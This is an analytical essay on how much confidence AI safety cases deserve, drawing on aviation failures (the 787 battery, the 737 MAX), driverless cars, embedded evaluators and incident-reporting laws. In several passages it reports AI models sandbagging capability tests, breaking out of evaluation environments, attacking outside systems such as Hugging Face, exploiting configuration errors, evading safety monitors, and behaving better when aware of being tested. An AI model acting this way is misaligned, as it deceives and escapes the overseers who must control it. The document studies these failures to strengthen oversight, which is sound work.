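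The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests in which models do badly at reasoning without writing down their steps, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might deliberately underperform on those tests. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

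The assumption that monitoring exposes 99% of the models that don't hide is also generous. Anthropic found its first three cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which Mowshowitz says it began doing only after events at OpenAI. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had left out. They contained a fourth incident from January 2026, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's own records for about seven months. These incidents don't directly test the monitoring of Anthropic's internal work, but they show that a lack of known incidents can mean nobody has looked in the right place.

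Good behaviour in a test is similarly ambiguous. After the incident at AISI, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which both Anthropic and AISI had found the most aggressive of the models tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

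## Judging how much confidence the safety argument deserves

A developer that calculates a very low probability of catastrophe may have reasoned incorrectly. The monitor might not cover all the traffic, or the red team might have missed the method a real adversary would use. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the figure therefore needs to know how likely the argument behind it is to be sound.

### The probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument

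Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that one in 20 such forecasts is wrong. The resulting 95% confidence describes how reliable the forecaster is. It would apply equally to a forecast that was itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

The two can be combined:

overall probability = P(argument sound) × calculated probability + P(argument unsound) × probability of failure in that case

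Suppose that an analysis gives one failure in a billion hours and there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong. If it is wrong, suppose the system fails once in 100,000 hours. The overall probability per hour is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, so improving the calculated figure to one in a trillion would change nothing. A flawed argument doesn't make a system dangerous, since its conclusion may still be true. But the result depends heavily on how badly the system would perform if the argument were wrong, and the argument itself can't supply that number.

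Aviation has the same problem, and its ban on catastrophic single failures limits the damage when a calculation turns out to be wrong.

The 95% confidence level on an upper bound holds only if the test attempts were independent and resembled real ones, so it does not include doubt about either condition.

A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim. Three hundred attempts without a miss justify only 78% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%, but 95% confidence that it is below 1% and 99.8% confidence that it is below 2%. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar choice for whole safety cases. A developer could claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack, or only that the probability of losses above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. The second claim is weaker but easier to support, and it shows how much risk remains.

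### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to see whether confidence in an AI safety case could be calculated. The method has three stages. First, the developer builds an argument in which every step follows logically and strong evidence supports every basic claim. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument, and the developer has to answer each one. Finally, someone assesses the remaining doubts and decides whether to accept them. An argument gets a probability only if it has passed the logical check.

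Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of an existing safety case template for cyber misuse. Developers would use the template to argue that a model can't give attackers significant help. Since nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, the developer promises to watch for new ones and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Barrett and colleagues expanded this promise into a claim that detecting a new kind of attack and taking the model offline would take at most seven days.

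Three smaller claims support the main one. Each needs evidence and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant, for example that a shutdown drill was representative of a real emergency. The argument also assumes that the three steps follow one another without delay, for a total of seven components. Barrett and colleagues gave each component an invented probability.

| Claim | Evidence supports it | Assumption holds | Product |
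|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The steps follow without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives about 0.17. None of the components looks hopeless, yet the argument as a whole is probably unsound. Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from one. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the method gives no confidence.

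Barrett and colleagues then asked how good the components would have to be to give 95% confidence in the claim. If all seven are equally likely to hold, each needs about 99.3%:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence that executives would shut down a profitable model on time, for example. A complete safety case has many more components, so each would need even higher confidence to reach the same overall confidence.

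| Components | Confidence if each has 99.3% and they are independent | Least possible confidence, however they are related | Needed in each for 95% overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 87% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 99.95% |

Even 95% would leave a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, five times the doubt that swamped the one-in-a-billion calculation.

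### What the arithmetic leaves out

The multiplication assumes that the components are independent, but Barrett and colleagues point out that they often aren't. The same team and budget might be responsible for detecting attacks, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. For redundant channels in an aircraft, a shared cause of failure makes the true risk higher than the calculated one. The safety argument, however, depends on every component holding, so if the same problems tend to undermine several at once, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product. With a hundred components at 99.3% each, the true figure could in principle lie anywhere between 30% and 99.3%, which is too wide a range to guide a decision.

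The calculation also assumes that the argument has only one line of support. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound and either was enough on its own, the chance that at least one was sound would be 96%. As with redundant components, the benefit shrinks if both can fail for the same reason. If both arguments relied on the same red-team results, and there was a 10% chance that those results were misleading enough to undermine both, the chance that at least one was sound couldn't exceed 90%.

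A more thorough safety case tends to score worse, because every additional claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the numbers to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues note that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend the method for comparisons. In the example, one defeater is evidence that earlier kinds of cyberattack went unnoticed for weeks, and another is evidence that companies under pressure don't follow their shutdown procedures. With invented values for the improvement, answering the first would raise the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and answering the second only to 0.20. A team with limited time could use this comparison to decide which to investigate first, even if it didn't believe any of the three figures.

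Practitioners are also sceptical of calculated confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of it and one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a more realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them.

### Language models as a panel of estimators

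The probabilities of the individual components usually come from expert judgement. The Delphi method is an established way to collect it, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to a panel of experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the estimates were close enough together. In the final average, the researchers gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed less between rounds.

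The panel first answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities matched the outcomes better than the human forecasts did. The panel was more likely to be wrong when its members disagreed more, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the original cyber template was valid. Seven estimates lay between 62% and 73%. The eighth defeater, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning (extra training that testers use to bring out hidden abilities), received 19%. Over ten repetitions, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

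This shows that the procedure is reproducible, which matters if outsiders are to check it, but reproducible estimates can all be wrong in the same way. Fifty instances of one model share the same training and the same blind spots, even if they are given different job titles. The panel also avoided extreme probabilities on the Metaculus questions, so the cluster around two-thirds may reflect the model's tendency to avoid extremes more than the strength of the defeaters. And questions about public events, which soon have a known answer, are a poor test of how well the panel can judge whether a safety argument is sound. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying on human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models.

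### Justifying the finished model or the way it was built

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have a problem more basic than their numerical estimates. AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers adopt the name without the method, the record of other industries is no longer evidence for AI safety cases.

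They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it offers evidence directly for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part, and their seven components suggest how much the template had left unstated.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers list the hazards first and record what they did about each at every stage. In their example, a model can help with weapons because its training data include relevant material, and the data are too vast to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings to discourage harmful answers. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the test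 is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

The criticism is fair, but a record of development decisions is less useful for AI than for aircraft. An engineer who adds a second hydraulic system knows fairly well how it will affect safety, while an AI developer who changes the training data often has to test the finished model to find out the effect.

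### Would a risk report be better?

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, doubts that companies should centre their public reporting on safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that they publish risk reports, which would gather the evidence, both reassuring and worrying, about the catastrophic risk a company currently poses. He expects that companies required to produce safety cases would produce bad ones, and that exposing a bad one wouldn't lead to strong action. Employees might also become less likely to look for evidence of danger. He still wants developers to say when they can no longer make a convincing case for safety, and perhaps to include an attempted safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

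Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence of risk throughout development. They say that Greenblatt's objection applies to the AI versions of safety cases, and that safety engineers have long made the same complaint about "paper safety", documents that exist only to confirm a decision.

That answers the objection to the method but not the one about incentives. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to write a weak safety case under any definition, and long-running complaints about paper safety suggest that established industries haven't solved this problem either. A document's title may matter less than whether it includes the unfavourable evidence. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but the August one uses eight numbered claims to support a conclusion, much like a safety case.

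### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI took a position between these views, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model learns by being rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a goal. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and it expects them to change as it learns more.

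Requiring the documentation during training partly answers the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, since the developer can still stop or change the run. It also makes the argument harder to write. OpenAI doubts that AI can match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A new airliner does much the same things as the last one, so engineers can start from a familiar list of hazards. A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, and the training may give it abilities that make the earlier evidence obsolete.

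Barrett and colleagues faced a version of this problem. The template relied on monitoring to deal with unknown kinds of attack, but nobody could estimate how well monitoring would detect an attack that nobody had imagined. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that the system could withstand an unforeseen attack that the monitoring missed.

### Outside assessors

People who write a safety case for their own product tend to reason towards the conclusion they need. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They therefore recommend that outsiders look for flaws in the argument, and cite a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch.

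Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites an attack by OpenAI's models that arose much earlier in development and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026, after details of the attack had become public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

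OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, test results and monitoring systems; some researchers |
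| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | The internal tests, during six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

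This is far more than outsiders can learn from a finished model. METR can also set its own priorities within the chosen run, and has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to test the monitors again. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

The access is still much narrower than an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to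 speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed in return that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because readers can't judge a favourable report without knowing what the assessors couldn't examine.

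A review that finds no flaws is more reassuring when the assessors have enough access to find them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety argument contains a serious flaw. If assessors would find such a flaw 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If their access lets them find it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. Talking to staff can make assessors more likely to find a flaw, because a safeguard that somebody has switched off may still appear in all the documentation. Even the better review leaves about a 1% chance of a serious flaw, which is far larger than a calculated failure probability of one in a billion.

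### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, may lead to more outside review. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting these commitments.

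OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will choose and presumably pay these auditors, so what the auditors can see will probably depend largely on their contracts. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must satisfy a regulator that can refuse to certify the aircraft.

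The companies' deadlines for control standards fall in January, after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but has no common benchmark for judging whether they are good enough.

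## Checking the estimate against experience in service

A safety estimate predicts how often a system will fail. Once the system is in service, we can use the number of failures and how much it has been used to calculate how likely that record would be if the estimate were right. The estimates for two Boeing aircraft failed this check badly, in both cases because of wrong assumptions rather than arithmetic errors.

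### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 went into service with two large lithium-ion batteries, a technology with almost no history in airliners. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent (overheat and release gas or liquid) about once in ten million flight hours. On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. By then, all the 787s in service had flown a total of less than 52,000 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

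If the estimate had been right, the expected number of events in that time would have been

52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052

and the probability of two or more would have been about

0.0052² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0000135

or 1 in 74,000. (Each aircraft carries two of these batteries. If Boeing meant the estimate for each battery separately, the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000, which is still too small to put down to bad luck.)

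Two events are a very small sample, but they are enough to show that the estimate was too low. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 215,000 hours to one in 7,000, so even its lower end is 47 times the estimate. A third battery failed in January 2014. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), the report on the second event, counted three failures in less than 250,000 hours and called the original calculation "probably inappropriate".

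The calculation was based on about 14,000 similar cells that GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, had in industrial use. None had failed, and the NTSB accepted that deriving a rate from such a record was normal practice. The rule of three gives the same figure if each cell ran for two years without a failure, since that record would support an upper limit of about one failure in ten million hours for an eight-cell battery. But that limit applies to cells in industrial use. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the cells operate in industry and in aircraft, although only the aircraft cells go through repeated changes of altitude, for example. All three failures happened in January to aircraft based in Tokyo, and the Japanese board thought that cold nights had possibly contributed.

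Boeing also assumed that if one cell overheated, the others would not. It had classified smoke with fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous. Its analysis found that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it required protection that would keep overcharging below one event in a billion flight hours. The NTSB ruled out overcharging as the cause of the Boston fire. A short circuit inside one cell had made it overheat, and the heat had spread to the other seven. The one-in-a-billion figure may have been correct for overcharging, but it did not cover internal short circuits.

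The evidence that heat would not spread came from a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a pre-production battery. The battery lacked the electrical grounding it would have in an aircraft, and the temperature was far below the permitted maximum. When a laboratory working with the NTSB repeated the ungrounded test at the maximum temperature, all eight cells overheated. In Japanese tests, the heat spread in both of the grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one.

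The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013 and let it fly again in April. By then Boeing had added insulation between the battery cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents to the outside. The box is meant to protect the aircraft even if every cell overheats, so safety depends much less on knowing the failure rate. The FAA took until 2024 to issue the guidance on justifying assumptions that the NTSB had requested after the fire.

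### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

The 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high. It relied on one sensor for that angle. On October 29, 2018, false sensor readings triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

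Aviation rules forbid any single failure that causes a catastrophe, but the ban does not apply to a failure condition that the manufacturer puts in a lower class. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) attributes this to Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the movement and counteract it immediately, without exceptional skill. On that assumption, an unwanted nose-down command would only add to the pilots' workload.

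Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the horizontal tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. A real sensor fault also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The accident crews therefore had to find the problem among several alarms that the test pilots never faced. The NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, pointed to a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what these crews experienced.

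Boeing had some evidence against the assumption. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no sign that the company told the FAA. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds without redoing its analysis of single and multiple failures.

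After the first 737 Max crash, the FAA sent airlines a directive on how pilots should respond. On December 3, 2018, it completed an estimate of the remaining risk, FlightGlobal reported. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes the main assumption, that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds. Even with that assumption, the FAA expected more than 15 further fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800, unless Boeing corrected MCAS.

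That estimate shows how much depended on the classification. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, 15 crashes in 30 years would be about one per 29 million flight hours. The FAA assumed that one false activation in 100 ended in a crash, so false activations would occur about once every 290,000 hours.

| Event | Rate per flight hour | Class | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False activation | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Passes |
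| False activation | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 35 times too high |
| Crash after a false activation | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 35 times too high |

The same sensor passes or fails depending on the severity class. This supports the view in *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the specialist blog Satcom Guru, that even a "hazardous" classification would have forced Boeing to use two channels.

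The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, which it expected by July 2019. The risk in the meantime looked small on the FAA's figures. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years, and fewer than 400 aircraft were flying. The chance of another crash in the next three months was therefore about 1%, but another aircraft did crash.

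The weak point in the estimate was again its assumption about pilots. The NTSB describes three flights on which a faulty sensor set off MCAS. On the first, the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew in the same aircraft switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. The other two flights crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed to cope, the chance of two or more crashes in three flights would be about 1 in 3,400. Other crews might have coped unreported, but there would have to be nearly 200 of them for the failure rate to be the assumed one in 100. A review by the National Academies later recommended broad changes to the FAA's method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

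### Why airliners are reliable anyway

John Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators come to trust complex machines, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that such mistakes are unavoidable. No test exactly reproduces the conditions of service, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. An airliner involves a great many of these judgements, and a target of one in a billion leaves almost no room for error in any of them. Some will be wrong even when everyone has acted reasonably, and Downer calls the resulting accidents "rational accidents".

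Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and investigators studying failures in depth. A new airliner resembles earlier ones, so most of what people have learned from decades of flying them still applies. On his account, the calculations do not establish the reliability, and an industry that copies them without the long service record and the cautious designs will not get the same result. The two Boeing cases fit this argument well because the battery was a new technology and MCAS was a new function, so the record of earlier airliners offered little evidence about either.

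The record itself is not in dispute. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million flights. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one per 12 million flight hours from all causes, including weather, crew error and collisions. Aviation's limit for catastrophic system failures alone, added together, is one per ten million hours. (Seven is a small number, and one year's rate can easily be off by a factor of two.)

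Defenders of the calculations reasonably reply that a new function has no service record to learn from. Automatic landing, which led regulators to adopt numerical targets, had none when it was introduced. Analysts who draw up a fault tree find weaknesses that designers can then remove, whether or not they trust the probability it gives. A service record is also much easier to interpret alongside a prediction. Two battery failures in a year might have been dismissed as early problems with a new aircraft, but compared with an estimate of one failure in ten million hours, they showed that Boeing had misunderstood something.

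Downer better explains why the fleet as a whole is so safe, since a calculation that omits design errors can't explain why there are so few of them. But his argument is a reason to keep making predictions, provided somebody compares them with the service record and acts when they differ. The FAA already had its estimate of 15 crashes three months before the second crash.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful middle case because much of their software is machine-learned, as an AI monitor's is, but car crashes are common enough for their rate to be measured. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Through June 2025, its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported 80% fewer crashes causing any injury than estimated for human drivers over that distance,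 and 91% fewer causing serious injury or death.

These figures don't depend on a fault tree or a red team, but they have limits. Waymo does the analysis itself. The comparison depends on how many minor crashes human drivers fail to report, which researchers have to estimate. Most of the miles were on city streets in places without snow, so they provide little evidence about driving on a motorway in winter. Waymo also updated its software over the period, so the 96 million miles reflect a series of versions more than the one in use at the end.

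The figures provide even less evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 30% chance of driving 96 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average.

Estimating deaths from more common crashes is unreliable, because the human ratio of serious to minor crashes may not hold for another kind of driver. Waymo's injury crashes were 20% of the human figure and its serious crashes were 9%, so its ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes was less than half the human one. Applying the human ratio would have overestimated Waymo's serious crashes. For a different kind of driver, it could just as easily underestimate them.

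### What record can AI safeguards build?

AI agents accumulate exposure much faster than aircraft do, so time is not the main obstacle to checking an estimate for them. The 787 fleet needed more than a year to reach 52,000 hours, whereas agents that work a billion hours a year reach 250 million hours in three months. If no catastrophe occurred in that time, and everyone could be sure of it, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ catastrophes per hour.

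One obstacle is how quickly developers replace their models. An airliner type stays in service for decades, but Anthropic published risk analyses for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in turn within about six months. Each new model is a potential adversary that may have abilities its predecessor lacked, so a monitor's good record against the old model may not apply to the new one. In Downer's terms, AI has the accumulated hours without the stable design that would make them relevant to new machines. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes, an observer who knew only that three models in a row had served without a serious incident would give the next model a 1 in 5 chance of a serious incident.

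Developers could slow this decay by keeping some safeguards the same from one model to the next. If the closed environment in which models run stays unchanged for years, its record of switching on, blocking traffic and keeping logs still applies to new models, though its record of containing a model carries over less easily because containment depends on what the model can do.

The other obstacle is that a missed act of sabotage, unlike an aircraft crash, is not obvious. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 show how incomplete the record can be. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so it missed three break-ins by its models until July. It also conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several.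 This is the same weakness as the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor. It did not result from a miscalculated failure rate, and a rule against single points of failure would have caught it.

The company then searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's closed environments to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, none of which compromised an outside system. This result is more informative than a statement that nothing serious happened, because it includes the small failures.

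Verbal ratings are harder to check against experience than numerical estimates, because no particular number of incidents contradicts "very low". Two battery failures were enough to contradict an estimate of one in ten million hours within days. Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August in response to the record, but outsiders could not tell whether that record had been mildly surprising under the earlier rating or as improbable as 1 in 74,000.

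### Stopping after an incident

Aviation regulators ground a fleet when the record shows that they have misunderstood a danger. AI developers have started to do something similar themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a temporary slowdown that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI cited the incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability.

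OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to stop the training run or evaluation. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which the FAA did not do after the Lion Air crash. In the earlier example of a rare misaligned model, stopping the agents within an hour instead of a day would cut harmful attempts from about 2,700 to about 114.

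The new measures were tested almost immediately. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Training resumed without live internet access. Like the steel box around the 787 battery, this change protects against a failure even if no one can predict how often it will happen.

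OpenAI paused quickly and, as far as is known, nobody had been hurt. The pause lasted 11 days, while the 787 was grounded for three months. OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was solved, whereas Boeing needed the FAA to approve its new battery design after tests that FAA specialists watched. Anthropic also paused some of its evaluations and higher-risk training over the summer and restarted most of them on its own judgement.

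### Reporting duties

Outsiders can use a service record only if companies have to share it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

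The shorter deadline helps most when other developers may have the same weakness. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own incidents, although no law was involved.

The laws will still give outsiders incomplete information. Only serious events qualify for reporting, so the configuration errors that Anthropic found would probably never appear in California's yearly summaries. Much of the risk also arises before a model is released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian law and the EU's AI Act, covers models that the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

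Regulators would need to know how many hours agents worked, which SB 53 does not require developers to report. They would also need to know what share of that work a monitor examined and how each incident was discovered. A company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them, so without this information the most careful developer could appear to have the worst record.

### Using minor events to measure rare ones

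Aviation investigators study precursors as well as crashes. Precursors are minor events that could have led to an accident if something else had gone wrong. One was the Lion Air flight on the day before the crash. After landing, the captain reported the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light to an engineer, but the aircraft took off again with the fault still there. The 787 battery also had precursors: a development battery caught fire while charging in 2006, and another released electrolyte during a test in 2009. The investigations suspected an internal short circuit both times, though they also suspected improper charging.

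The appeal of precursors is that they are frequent enough to count:

accidents per year = precursors per year × share of precursors that become accidents

But counting precursors is not enough by itself. Suppose a developer records 3,000 of them in a year and none leads to serious harm. By the rule of three, the share that become accidents could be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 3,000 precursors a year, that gives an upper bound of three accidents a year. The developer would get the same bound from a year without accidents, without counting any precursors.

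The count adds information when the second factor comes from a separate source, such as the known failure rate of the remaining channel in aviation or a red-team evaluation for AI. Suppose that 200 harmful or reckless actions a year get past the first safeguard, and that the second safeguard missed 2% of such actions in tests. The developer should expect about four a year to get past both. If a thorough search of the records finds 12, the test was probably unlike real use, because the chance of finding at least 12 would be only about 1 in 1,000 if the 2% were right. The same check showed that the 787 estimate was wrong, and a developer can make it without waiting for a catastrophe.

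Several kinds of minor event could serve this purpose.

| Minor event | More serious event it may warn of | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A training task that rewards cheating | A model that does harm to complete a task | The developer removes obvious cheating and leaves subtle cheating |
| A configuration error that a model uses harmlessly | A model that reaches outside systems | A more capable model does more with the same error |
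| A safeguard that turns out to be switched off | Harmful acts that nobody sees | Outages that nobody found are missing |
| A correct alarm that a reviewer dismisses | A real warning that staff ignore | Reviewers take more care when they expect a check |

The contractor traffic that ran for eleven months without filters belongs in the third row.

The first row has the best evidence of a causal link. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including some that models could pass by cheating. To test the effect of such tasks, it trained a model on 80 that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its closed environment, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models,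 did not behave as badly.

This makes the share of faulty training tasks a reasonable thing to track, but it does not supply the second factor in the formula, because nobody knows how much serious misbehaviour to expect if 10% of tasks are faulty, or 1%. The experiment involved one model and an extreme proportion of faulty tasks. Reviewers can also miscount the faults. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

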